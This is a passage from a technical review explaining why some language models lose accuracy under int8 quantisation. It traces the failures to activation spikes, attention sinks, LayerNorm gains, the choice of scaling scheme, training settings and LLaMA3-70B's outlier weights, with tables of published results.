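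y_k ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] · (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀ S_k h

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and S_k is a symmetric matrix that collects all these weights. For the channels that spike, one eigenvalue λ of S_k far exceeds the others. Only the matching direction s then matters:

y_k ≈ λ (s·h)² = λ · d · cos²θ

where d is the number of channels and θ is the angle between h and s. The factor d appears because RMSNorm, before its learned gain, gives every vector a length of √d.

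This formula shows how the same weights can produce such different outputs for different tokens. The output is around λ for a vector in a random direction, because cos²θ averages 1/d, but it reaches 4,096λ for a vector exactly along s in Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels. According to Sun and colleagues, the spike channels share nearly the same direction s, so they spike together and their values keep almost fixed ratios to one another.

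The next normalisation brings the spike back down. Ignoring the learned gain again, RMSNorm turns channel i of a vector x into √d · xᵢ / ‖x‖. No channel can exceed ‖x‖, the length of the whole vector, so no normalised value can exceed √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. A spike in the thousands therefore enters the next block as 64 at most, while the token's other channels shrink almost to zero. Since the spike channels keep their ratios, different spike tokens come out as nearly the same vector. Their keys are also nearly the same, so a head can learn queries that reliably match them, which is how spikes lead to attention sinks in these models.

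### Why the first token triggers it

In most language models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Its attention output is therefore always the same matrix multiplied by its own vector, whatever the text. Training can shape this matrix so that it turns the first token towards s. When Sun and colleagues tested the whole vocabularies of seven models, over 98% of tokens spiked in first position, and the exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training. The tokens that spiked in first position rarely did so elsewhere.

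Full stops and newlines reach a similar state through a different mechanism. Their vectors line up with the learned gains of the early normalisation layers, so the outputs of those layers are unusually large for these tokens. Many attention heads then make the tokens attend mostly to themselves.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the first token's isolation in statistical terms. Later tokens average the value vectors of many tokens, which reduces variation, since the mean of ten unrelated vectors has a tenth of their variance. The first token skips this averaging. To test whether this matters, they altered Llama 2 7B so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself, and it immediately became a new sink. Scaling up the difference between its attention output and the average had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output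 by the same factor did not, which is consistent with an amplifier that responds to direction.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both accounts locate the extreme values in the output of a feed-forward block and connect them with attention to uninformative tokens. They disagree about whether attention sinks need extreme values. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that near-zero attention weights force these values up. Sun and colleagues consider them a by-product of pre-norm, because when they trained models with normalisation arranged differently, the sinks remained but the extreme values shrank or nearly vanished. Doubling the training data also roughly halved the largest value in their runs, although under the "do nothing" account it should have grown.

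Extreme activations also appear at different depths, in late layers in BERT and in early blocks in Llama. BERT's post-norm design is a likely reason. It rescales the residual stream after every addition, so an extreme value from an early layer could not pass through the rest of the network unchanged.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether softmax attention is involved. Hybrid models use softmax attention in only some layers. The others use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In ten hybrids with one softmax layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest value in each stretch of linear layers came directly before the softmax layer at least 99.4% of the time. When the researchers trained models with the softmax layer at a different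 depth, this spike moved with it. In one case they examined in detail, the softmax layer cancelled the spike straight after using it. A by-product of accumulation in the residual stream would be unlikely to follow the softmax layer this closely, so the results favour the core of the "do nothing" account. Adding gates to the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but did not remove them.

The details of the amplifier are less well supported. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found that SiLU was close to an identity function only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23, whereas an identity function would give 1.

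The quadratic growth does not depend on that assumption. If one input channel has a very large value x, both weighted sums grow in proportion to x. SiLU either passes the first sum or blocks it, and the products that get through grow as x². In Llama 3.2 1B the decisive channel is number 894. For the first token of one random sequence, this channel held 8.8 while all the others stayed below 2, and the largest outputs reached about 400. Mao and colleagues also fed the block random numbers. The block produced a spike when the largest number was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or 1742.

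Their last experiment fits less well with their claim that this one channel controls the spike. They overwrote the channel for the first token and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The token kept about 89% of the attention at every value they tried down to −2.5, including zero, and its share fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. Either the other channels are enough to trigger the block, which is possible if the triggering direction is spread over many channels, or the sink needs only a small spike.

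Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, ask why no block in the middle of the network removes the spike. In four models of 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters, they found that the matrices that read the residual stream have unusually small weights on the spike channels, while the matrices that write to it do not. Later blocks therefore keep adding to these channels but hardly respond to what they contain. During training, this pattern became clear in the feed-forward blocks after 2,300 steps, and the amplifier became clear after 4,500. They acknowledge that this order does not prove that one causes the other.

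The paper's term "read-blindness" overstates the pattern. In the most extreme layer of its 1.28-billion-parameter model, the typical spike channel scores 0.75 for the value matrix, on a scale where 0.5 is average. By the paper's formula, this corresponds to weights about 58% as large as average.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also dispute the claim that spike channels share one direction, s. They found a typical cosine similarity of 0.53 between the channels' directions, against 0.46 for ordinary channels. But this figure is an average over all layers, and Sun and colleagues make their claim only for the one or two blocks that create or cancel the spike, so the average could easily hide strong alignment in those blocks.

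Softmax attention seems to make training favour spikes, and a feed-forward block in a pre-norm model can produce them efficiently. Attention sinks can also form in other ways, so the size of the spikes depends heavily on the model's design.

### How a learned gain enlarges or hides an outlier

LayerNorm and RMSNorm multiply each channel by a learned gain that is the same for every token, so a large gain can turn a channel with moderately large activations into an outlier across the whole text.

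In a BERT model fine-tuned for SST-2, Wei and colleagues found that channel 308 of one LayerNorm had both an unusually large gain and an unusually large output, and that the LayerNorm's outputs extended to about −60. Channel 308 is also one of the two that Kovaleva and colleagues switched off in their experiments on BERT-base. To measure how much of the damage came from the gain, Wei and colleagues rounded the outputs of 12 LayerNorms to 6 bits, first with the gain included and then with it divided out. Cosine similarity with the unrounded output ranged from 93.3% to 98.6% with the gain, and from 98.7% to 99.4% without it.

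The gain can also help create a spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the spike in Qwen3-4B appears in a single layer, layer 7. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block magnifies the first token much more than the others, because the first token's large values are in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification.

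The gain can also shrink a spike that already exists. With 4,096 channels, normalisation limits a spike to 64 before the gain is applied. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 0.006 on one outlier channel, which would reduce 64 to about 0.4. The next linear layer then receives an ordinary value in that channel, even if the residual stream holds a value in the thousands.

The position of the normalisation probably explains the contrast with BERT. In a post-norm model, the normalised vector is also the residual stream, so a channel stays large only if it is large after LayerNorm. In a pre-norm model, the stream bypasses the normalisation, so a small gain affects only the copy that enters the block.

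### Spikes at the input of the down-projection

Gated feed-forward blocks contain another extreme value, which no normalisation reduces. The down-projection produces the spike in the residual stream, and its input, the product SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h, already contains a huge value.

In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues traced the activation spike to inner neuron 7890, which has exceptionally large weights in both W_gate and W_up. Only the first token activated this neuron strongly. Its weights in the down-projection are nearly all close to zero, but a few large ones send its value to channels such as 2533. Mao and colleagues, using a different method, also identified neuron 7890 as one of two that dominate the spike.

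To see what this means for int8, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, ran 512 text samples through a range of language models and recorded the largest input to every linear layer. In models with gated blocks, the extreme inputs were at the down-projections of early and late layers, where, according to Sun and colleagues, blocks create and cancel the spike. These inputs occurred at a couple of tokens per text, such as the start marker, a newline or an apostrophe, and usually only at the first appearance of that token.

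A few layers caused nearly all the damage. Yang and colleagues ranked the linear layers by the ratio between the largest and the median token scale, then quantised the inputs of only four layers at a time. Quantising the inputs of the four highest-ranked layers raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.84 to 15.09 in Llama 2 13B and from 8.35 to 69.45 in Mistral 7B. Doing the same for four layers from the middle or bottom of the ranking changed perplexity by less than 0.1 in all four models tested.

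They also converted all the linear layers of three Llama 2 models to W8A8, with one dynamic scale per activation tensor.

| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, W8A8 | Mean accuracy on four tasks, 16-bit (%) | Mean accuracy, W8A8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.27 | 8.63 | 69.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.79 | 34.09 | 72.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.22 | 8.06 | 76.7 | 66.9 |

The middle-sized model lost the most accuracy, so size alone does not predict the damage. With one scale per token, the loss was negligible. We would expect this if the extreme activations were spikes, because per-token scales confine the effect of spikes to a few rows, whereas an outlier channel would have affected every row.

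### Which tensors each scheme rounds

Extreme activations can appear in the residual sum, the normalised vector that enters the next block, and the input of the down-projection. Quantisation schemes differ in which of these they round.

| Scheme | Residual sum | Normalised vector | Down-projection input | Values that share the spike's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Floating point | Floating point | Floating point | None |
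| Dynamic-range, per-token | Floating point | Int8 | Int8 | The same token's other channels |
| W8A8 for multiplications only, per-tensor | Floating point | Int8 | Int8 | All tokens |
| Full-integer | Int8 | Int8 | Int8 | All tokens, including those in the residual sum |

Suppose the first token in a pre-norm model has a spike of 2,000, while all ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1. Full-integer conversion has to fit the residual sum for every token into one static range. Even if the zero-point can be chosen freely, the step is about 7.9, so any value within 3.9 of zero rounds to 0. Fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary values stay nonzero, even in tokens without the spike. Normalisation happens after this rounding, so it cannot recover the lost values.

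A scheme that converts only the matrix multiplications leaves that sum in floating point. The spike reaches the quantiser only after normalisation, as a value of 64 multiplied by the channel's gain. If the gain is 1 and the whole tensor shares one scale, the step is 0.5, which is still coarse for the other tokens. If the gain is 0.006, the spike no longer affects the range. Per-token scales prevent the spike from affecting other tokens at either gain. The first token can still lose its own small values, but this removes little information because, after normalisation, that token is nearly the same vector in every text.

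A model with enormous residual values can tolerate W8A8 when the inputs to its linear layers stay modest. Yang and colleagues measured this pattern in language models with the older two-matrix feed-forward block. In gated models, the down-projection input is the main weak point, but it is a serious problem only when many tokens share a scale.

BERT is more vulnerable because its large gains carry outlier channels into every linear layer, where per-token scales cannot isolate them. But the unnormalised residual sum seems to be the worse problem, since Q8BERT, which kept LayerNorm in floating point and used dynamic scales, scored far higher on QNLI than the 2021 version that rounded every activation.

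## Why models of similar size differ

Int8 fails on a large minority of models, and a model's size is a poor predictor of whether it will fail. In *Efficient Post-Training Quantization with FP8 Formats*, Shen, Mellempudi and colleagues (2023) converted 75 network architectures to several 8-bit formats and ran them on more than 200 tasks. A workload (one model on one task) passed if its score fell by no more than 1% relative to its 32-bit score. The table compares int8 with E4M3, an 8-bit floating-point format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

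| Workloads that passed | Int8 | E4M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 57.89% | 73.68% |
| Language | 67.65% | 96.32% |
| All | 65.87% | 92.64% |

Both formats used one scale per output channel for weights and one per tensor for activations. The int8 activation scales were static for vision models and dynamic for language models, while the E4M3 figures all come from static scales. The language models also went through SmoothQuant at its default strength. This method, from Xiao and colleagues, shifts part of an outlier's size from the activations into the weights. Int8 still failed on about a third of the language workloads.

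The percentages match 137 of 208 workloads for int8 and 214 of 231 for E4M3, so the int8 tests probably left out 23 workloads. If int8 had passed all 23, its pass rate would still be only 69%.

The individual results show that the failures have little to do with size. In Lambada, the task in the last three rows, a language model predicts the final word of a passage.

| Model | Task | 32-bit | Int8 | Relative change |
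|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image classification | 0.7615 | 0.7595 | −0.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Image classification | 0.7444 | 0.7253 | −2.6% |
| BERT-base | STS-B | 0.8975 | 0.8809 | −1.8% |
| BERT-large | CoLA | 0.6257 | 0.6389 | +2.1% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | Lambada | 0.5764 | 0.5977 | +3.7% |
| BLOOM-176B | Lambada | 0.6777 | 0.6899 | +1.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | Lambada | 0.7908 | 0.7155 | −9.5% |

LLaMA-65B lost almost a tenth of its score, while BLOOM-176B, with nearly three times as many parameters, improved slightly.

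LLaMA-65B can do well in int8. When Xiao and colleagues converted it, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 6.17 to 6.20. They gave each token its own activation scale and set SmoothQuant's strength to 0.8 instead of the usual 0.5. Shen and colleagues used a different measure, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But LLaMA's gated feed-forward blocks produce spikes in a few tokens, and per-token scales stop those spikes from affecting how other tokens are quantised, unlike the per-tensor scales that Shen and colleagues used.

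### A threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

The idea that size causes the problem goes back to *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which reported that large outlier channels appear systematically once language models reach about 6.7 billion parameters, and that ordinary int8 conversion then breaks down. The paper counted a channel as an outlier if its values exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and for more than 6% of tokens.

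OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, fits this description well. Xiao and colleagues measured its average accuracy on four tasks (Lambada and three multiple-choice tests). When quantised to int8 with one activation scale per token, OPT-6.7B fell from 64.9% to 42.5%, and OPT-13B from 65.6% to 33.0%. The int8 models with 13 billion or more parameters did barely better than guessing, which would score about 31% because two of the tests offer two choices, one offers four, and a guess on Lambada is almost never right.

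The failure of per-token scales suggests that OPT's outliers occupy the same channels in every token. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that gave each activation channel its own scale. OPT-66B scored 69.4% in this simulation, compared with 32.9% with per-token scales and 69.5% in 16-bit form.

Other models do not fit the threshold. BERT-base has only 110 million parameters, yet its accuracy on QNLI fell close to chance when Bondarenko and colleagues rounded all its activations, including the residual sums. Llama 2 13B lost more accuracy than Llama 2 70B in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The threshold therefore applies, at most, to certain model families under certain quantisation schemes.

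### Three models above 100 billion parameters

Xiao and colleagues also converted the three largest open language models of 2022: OPT-175B, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B. The table gives average accuracy before they applied their own method.

| Version | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 71.6% | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| W8A8, one dynamic scale per activation tensor | 32.3% | 64.2% | 26.9% |
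| W8A8, one dynamic scale per token | 31.7% | 67.4% | 26.7% |
| Guessing | about 31% | about 31% | about 27% |

GLM-130B's scores come from a different set of tests, so only the changes within its column are meaningful. The per-token version also used a separate scale for each group of weights.

OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but on the same tests, OPT's accuracy fell to chance after int8 quantisation while BLOOM's fell by four points. Using a separate scale for each token recovered most of BLOOM's loss but did not help OPT or GLM. BLOOM's remaining outliers are therefore probably confined to a few tokens, while OPT and GLM have outlier channels that persist across the whole text.

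OPT and GLM also seem to fail for different reasons. Wei and colleagues' method moves LayerNorm's learned gain to a later point in the network and clips the most extreme tokens. When Xiao and colleagues tried it with static per-tensor scales, GLM-130B's accuracy rose to 63.5%, but OPT-175B's stayed at 31.7% and BLOOM-176B's dropped to 54.1%, ten points below plain W8A8.

This comparison shows that size alone does not determine how much damage quantisation causes. It cannot show what does, because the three models also differ in training data, architecture, optimisation settings and the number format used in training. Separating these factors requires training the same model several times, changing one setting at a time.

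### Training the same model in different ways

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained several versions of a 6-billion-parameter language model from scratch, each for up to 75,000 steps. They converted each version to 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), with a separate scale for each token's activations and each output channel's weights, then averaged the relative change in score over eight tasks.

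The experiments varied weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and the 16-bit number format. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Gradient clipping scales down unusually large gradients, and dropout switches off a random share of a block's outputs during training. The number format was either fp16, which has 5 exponent bits, or bf16, which has 8 and so covers a far wider range of magnitudes but with less precision.

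| Setting | Mean change in score after int8 conversion |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, without gradient clipping | 0.1: −0.09%; 0.01: −0.26%; 0.001: −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | On: +0.41%; off: −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0: +0.32%; 0.1: +0.31%; 0.4: −0.27%; 0.8: −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.1 | bf16: +0.32%; fp16: −0.76% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16: +0.77%; fp16: −1.73% |

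The type of positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, made almost no difference. Three versions with different embeddings came within 0.06% of one another.

Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings: weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16. They report in their introduction that int8 conversion lowered its average score by 0.24%, but elsewhere in the paper they give a loss of 0.26% and a gain of 0.08%. Any of these changes is negligible, whereas OPT-66B lost 42% on three of the same tasks under a similar scheme. A model nearly eight times as large as the supposed threshold can therefore still convert well.

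Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation of why OPT and BLOOM differ is less secure. OPT was an fp16 model and BLOOM a bf16 model, which matches the direction of the controlled results. But the worst 6-billion-parameter version lost only 1.73%, so none of the four settings came close to reproducing OPT's collapse. The damage grew with training, however, and the effects might compound over a full run. Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. Among the bf16 versions, for example, the one with less weight decay did better, contrary to the trend in the first row. The team trained only 17 models, which left little room for repeats.

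Ahmadian and colleagues did not find an internal measurement that explains every case. Their fp16 model had 6.9 times the rounding error of their bf16 model at the input of one attention layer, and about twice the spread in its LayerNorm gains. This fits the earlier finding that gains enlarge outliers. But every gain in OPT's 6.7-billion-parameter model is exactly 1, so the gains cannot have enlarged its outliers. BLOOM's gains are five times as spread out as those of Ahmadian and colleagues' own model, yet BLOOM still quantises well. The outlier count from *LLM.int8()* did not clearly correlate with the damage either.

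OPT's LayerNorm gains may explain why Wei and colleagues' method did not help OPT-175B. If these gains also equal 1, taking them out of LayerNorm changes nothing.

Because every token had its own scale, these experiments mainly tested for outlier channels. A model with huge spikes in one or two tokens could pass the same test and still fail under the static per-tensor scales of a full-integer conversion.

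### Design choices that change the size of spikes

To study spikes, Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then retrained it from scratch, each time changing one part of the design or training recipe. The table gives the largest activation and the perplexity for the main variants. The last column is calculated by dividing the largest activation by 127, which gives the step size a symmetric int8 scale would need to cover it.

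| Variant | Perplexity | Largest activation | Int8 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 30 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 520 | 4.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 92 | 0.7 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 1.2 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 97 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 291 | 2.3 |
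| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 | 1.5 |

Sandwich normalisation applies a second normalisation to each block's output before it joins the residual stream, which limits how much a single block can add. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately, so a spike in one channel no longer shrinks the token's other channels and is less useful to attention heads.

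These models predict text about equally well, but their largest activations differ by a factor of more than 100. A quantiser can therefore have to cover very different ranges of activations in two models of the same size and similar quality. Weight decay acts in the same direction here as in the int8 experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues.

Smaller heads also reduce the peaks, but they raise perplexity. With 8 dimensions per head, the peak is only 291, and perplexity rises from 10.1 to 11.3. Part of that increase comes from the loss of total attention capacity. When Sun and colleagues compensated by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, perplexity was 10.7 and the peak was 1,205. They argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink token's key well apart from all the other keys.

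The feed-forward design mattered less than the mechanism of spike formation might suggest. Replacing the gated block with an ordinary GELU block left the peak at 3,369. Even an attention-only model reached 637, though its spikes built up gradually over many layers instead of in one step.

The largest peaks came from a change in the training data that would not normally be listed as a quantisation risk. When the training loss covered only positions after the first 1,024 tokens, the peak rose to 38,470 with no change in perplexity, while attention sinks fell from 46% to 13% on Sun and colleagues' measure. Checking a model's perplexity or counting its attention sinks would therefore not reveal such a rise.

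Sun and colleagues did not convert any of these models to int8, and the effect of a smaller peak depends on the quantisation scheme. Suppose a token has one spike and its other 4,095 channels have a standard deviation of 1. If full-integer conversion rounds the residual sum, cutting the peak from 3,818 to 92 reduces the rounding step from 30 to 0.7. A step of 30 would round nearly all the ordinary values to zero, while a step of 0.7 would keep them at an SQNR of about 14 dB, which is much better but still poor for int8.

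Differences between peaks in the thousands matter mainly when the software rounds the residual stream itself. A scheme that converts only the matrix multiplications would gain much less from smaller peaks. Before the learned gain, RMSNorm turns a spike of 3,818 into 64.0 and a spike of 520 into 63.5. Sandwich normalisation reduces the peak by a factor of seven, but neither it nor removing weight decay would much change the range of the tensor that enters the next linear layer.

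### Models whose attention heads can switch off

If heads create extreme values because softmax does not let them ignore every token, a better way to ignore tokens should reduce the damage from int8. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this in *Quantizable Transformers* with two changes to attention. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the output of softmax slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

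clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(a) + γ, 0, 1)

with γ ≤ 0 and ζ ≥ 1. For example, if γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any share below 2.9% becomes exactly zero. In a text of 128 tokens, equal attention to every token gives each a share of 0.8%, so all of them become zero and the head adds nothing. The head no longer needs a large gap between its scores, or the extreme activations that produce one.

The second change, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. A small extra network computes this number from the token's current vector, and can switch the head off for that token by making the number close to zero.

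Both changes greatly reduced the damage in BERT-base. Int8 conversion raised the standard model's perplexity from 4.49 to about 1,300, compared with a rise from 4.39 to 4.52 with clipped softmax and from 4.45 to 4.65 with gates. The models were newly trained and had almost the same architecture, size and quality before conversion, so the results are strong evidence that the attention mechanism caused most of the damage in BERT.

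OPT-125M is about the same size as BERT-base, but quantisation raised the standard model's perplexity much less, from 15.84 to 21.18. With gates, perplexity rose only from 15.55 to 16.02. Clipped softmax, which had protected BERT, made the damage to OPT worse, and perplexity rose from 16.29 to 37.20.

Sun and colleagues tested gates in their 7-billion-parameter model, following *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Gates that depended on the token's current vector cut the peak to 186 with one gate per head and to 202 with one per channel. The peak was still 1,884 with a learned but constant gate per head, and 1,755 with a gate that depended only on the token's position. To replace a spike, the gate apparently has to respond to the context, just as an attention head does when it attends to a sink in some contexts and not in others.

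Bondarenko and colleagues measured int8 accuracy only in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, while Sun and colleagues measured peaks in a model about five times larger. Neither tested int8 accuracy in a gated language model with 7 billion parameters or more. In such a model, a large effect seems likely for schemes that round the residual stream, but is less certain for schemes with per-token scales, which already handle spikes well.

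### Peaks in released models

Developers rarely publish controlled variants, so users have to compare the models available for download. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens in total) and recorded the largest absolute activation anywhere in each network. The table shows the results for models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

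| Model | Type | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 132 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | about 1,850 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Dense | at least 157,696 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Dense | 696,320 |

The largest activation value can differ by a factor of more than 5,000 between models of similar size. If the residual stream were quantised with a single symmetric int8 scale, the rounding step would be about 1 in one model and 5,483 in another. In 22 of the 24 models in the main analysis, the largest value was in the residual stream, so schemes that keep the stream in floating point avoid rounding that value directly.

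Size has some influence within a family. In Qwen2.5, the peak rises from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, however, the 9-billion-parameter model has a lower peak than the 2-billion-parameter model. The roughly fourfold growth within Qwen2.5 is small compared with the differences between families.

Peaks can rise or fall from one generation of a model family to the next. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at all three sizes that Chen and colleagues compared, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 17,664, while its 9-billion-parameter successor peaked at 956. Peaks also rose steeply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but that comparison is less reliable because only the Gemma 3 models had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow users' requests. A developer who has successfully converted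 one generation therefore cannot assume that the same settings will suit the next.

A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks side by side and sends each token through only a few of them. Chen and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found that the dense model's peak was 23.4 times the mixture-of-experts model's in Qwen3, and 14 times in Qwen3.5. Both pairs come from Qwen, and other differences in training could have contributed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, reached at least 43,008, more than either of the dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the architecture alone does not guarantee low peaks.

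Instruction tuning evidently does not remove a weakness created in pretraining. Chen and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning. The peak stayed at 7,968 in the smallest model, rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the middle one, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the largest. The changes were mainly in late layers, while the high plateau in the middle of the network remained. Xiao and colleagues found that the accuracy of OPT-IML-30B, an instruction-tuned version of OPT, fell from 69.12% to 4.21% on Lambada under plain int8 quantisation (W8A8).

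The effect of longer training is unclear. Chen and colleagues measured four checkpoints of the Ling-mini model between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens, and the peak rose steadily from 7,648 to 10,240. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, doubling the data roughly halved the peak. However, Chen and colleagues followed a single model through its training, while Sun and colleagues compared separate runs with different token budgets. The amounts of data also differed by a factor of about 100.

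Chen and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes the differences. They used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the peaks could be higher in longer texts. The peak is also an incomplete measure of risk. In their small int8 test, two models with peaks below 1,000 still had much larger rounding errors than another model in the same family.

### Optimisers and learning rates

Some of the variation may come from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, which scales the update separately for each weight. According to Chen and colleagues, *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes extreme activations partly to this scaling. It treats each channel as a separate axis, which could make it easier for a few channels to grow far larger than the rest. The paper proposes a modified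 optimiser, OrthoAdam, and a softmax that lets an attention head's weights sum to less than one.

There is more evidence on the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the updates. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of intermediate training checkpoints from six families of open language models. One of the models, SmolLM3, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, and its quantisation error barely changed over most of that period. When the learning rate began to fall towards zero, as it usually does at the end of training, the error rose sharply even though the unquantised model was improving.

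Earlier studies concluded that models become harder to quantise as they train on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that those studies did not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning-rate schedule. To separate them, they trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered its learning rate at different points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. The final quantisation error was similar each time.

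They also found that some training choices improve the quantised model with little or no harm to the original. Of two learning rates that gave similar results before quantisation, the higher one gave a smaller error afterwards. More weight decay also helped, but by a smaller amount. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a better 3-bit model than lowering the learning rate did, although the averaged model was slightly worse before quantisation.

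All these results concern weights at 3 or 4 bits, with activations left in floating point. They do not directly explain why models fail at W8A8, and a rough calculation suggests that the effect on 8-bit weights would be small. Near the end of training, a random error with variance s²/12 in every weight raises the loss by about

½ · (s²/12) · tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace tr(H) measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model, this trace rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, in step with the quantisation error. But the step s also matters. For the same range, 8 bits give 255 steps instead of 15, so s is 17 times smaller and the predicted rise in loss is 289 times smaller. A model that loses 5% at 4 bits would lose about 0.02% at 8 bits. Real rounding errors are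 not fully random, and the formula breaks down for large errors, so this is only an estimate.

The learning rate might still affect int8 through the activations. When Sun and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in one run instead of lowering it to a tenth of its initial value, the peak activation was 2,870 instead of 3,818, but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. A reduction of a quarter is small compared with the effects of normalisation and gates. 8-bit weights would cause serious damage by themselves only if a few of them were far larger than the others that share their scale.

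## When the weights are the cause

Most of the failures described so far began with the activations, and int8 weights did not harm BERT-base. But LLaMA3-70B, a language model that Meta released in April 2024, loses much of its accuracy when only its weights are converted to int8, even with a separate scale for every output channel.

### LLaMA3-70B and its relatives

*The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B with Per-Channel Quantization* (Qin, 2024) reports how a range of popular language models performed on eight sets of multiple-choice questions after conversion to W8A8. LLaMA3-70B's average accuracy fell from about 74.1% to 45.4%. Guessing would score about 34%, since five of the tests mostly offer four choices and three offer two.

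The vulnerability extended to LLaMA3.1-70B, the instruction-tuned versions of both models, and two models that outside developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA3-70B. Yet LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-72B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3 and Falcon-40B typically lost less than 1%. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model was one of the weaker performers in this group, losing about 1.5%.

The quantisation scheme partly explains these robust results. Qin gave each token its own activation scale, whereas LLaMA2-70B lost almost ten points when Yang and colleagues used one scale per activation tensor. Qin's claim that LLaMA3-70B is the only sensitive model holds for the models and scheme tested, but those models did not include OPT-175B, which falls to chance even with per-token scales.

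To find the cause, Qin kept the activations at 16 bits and quantised only the weights (W8A16). The accuracy of the LLaMA3-70B models still dropped sharply, so rounding the activations could not be the main problem. Large activations could still contribute, because the error in a layer's output is Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the rounding error of weight i and xᵢ is the activation it multiplies. A large activation therefore amplifies the error of its weight. *Astro* (2026), a method for protecting models against outliers, treats this amplification as a major source of damage in weight-only quantisation. The weights themselves must be examined to tell whether large activations or large weights are responsible.

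### A few columns that spoil every row

Qin compared the V matrix, which computes the attention values, in the first block of each of four models. The last column of the table shows the largest weight divided by 127, which is the int8 step for the output channel that contains that weight.

| Model | Largest weight | Int8 step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 93 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 92.5 | 0.73 |
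| LLaMA2-70B | 0.07 | 0.00055 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.05 | 0.00039 |

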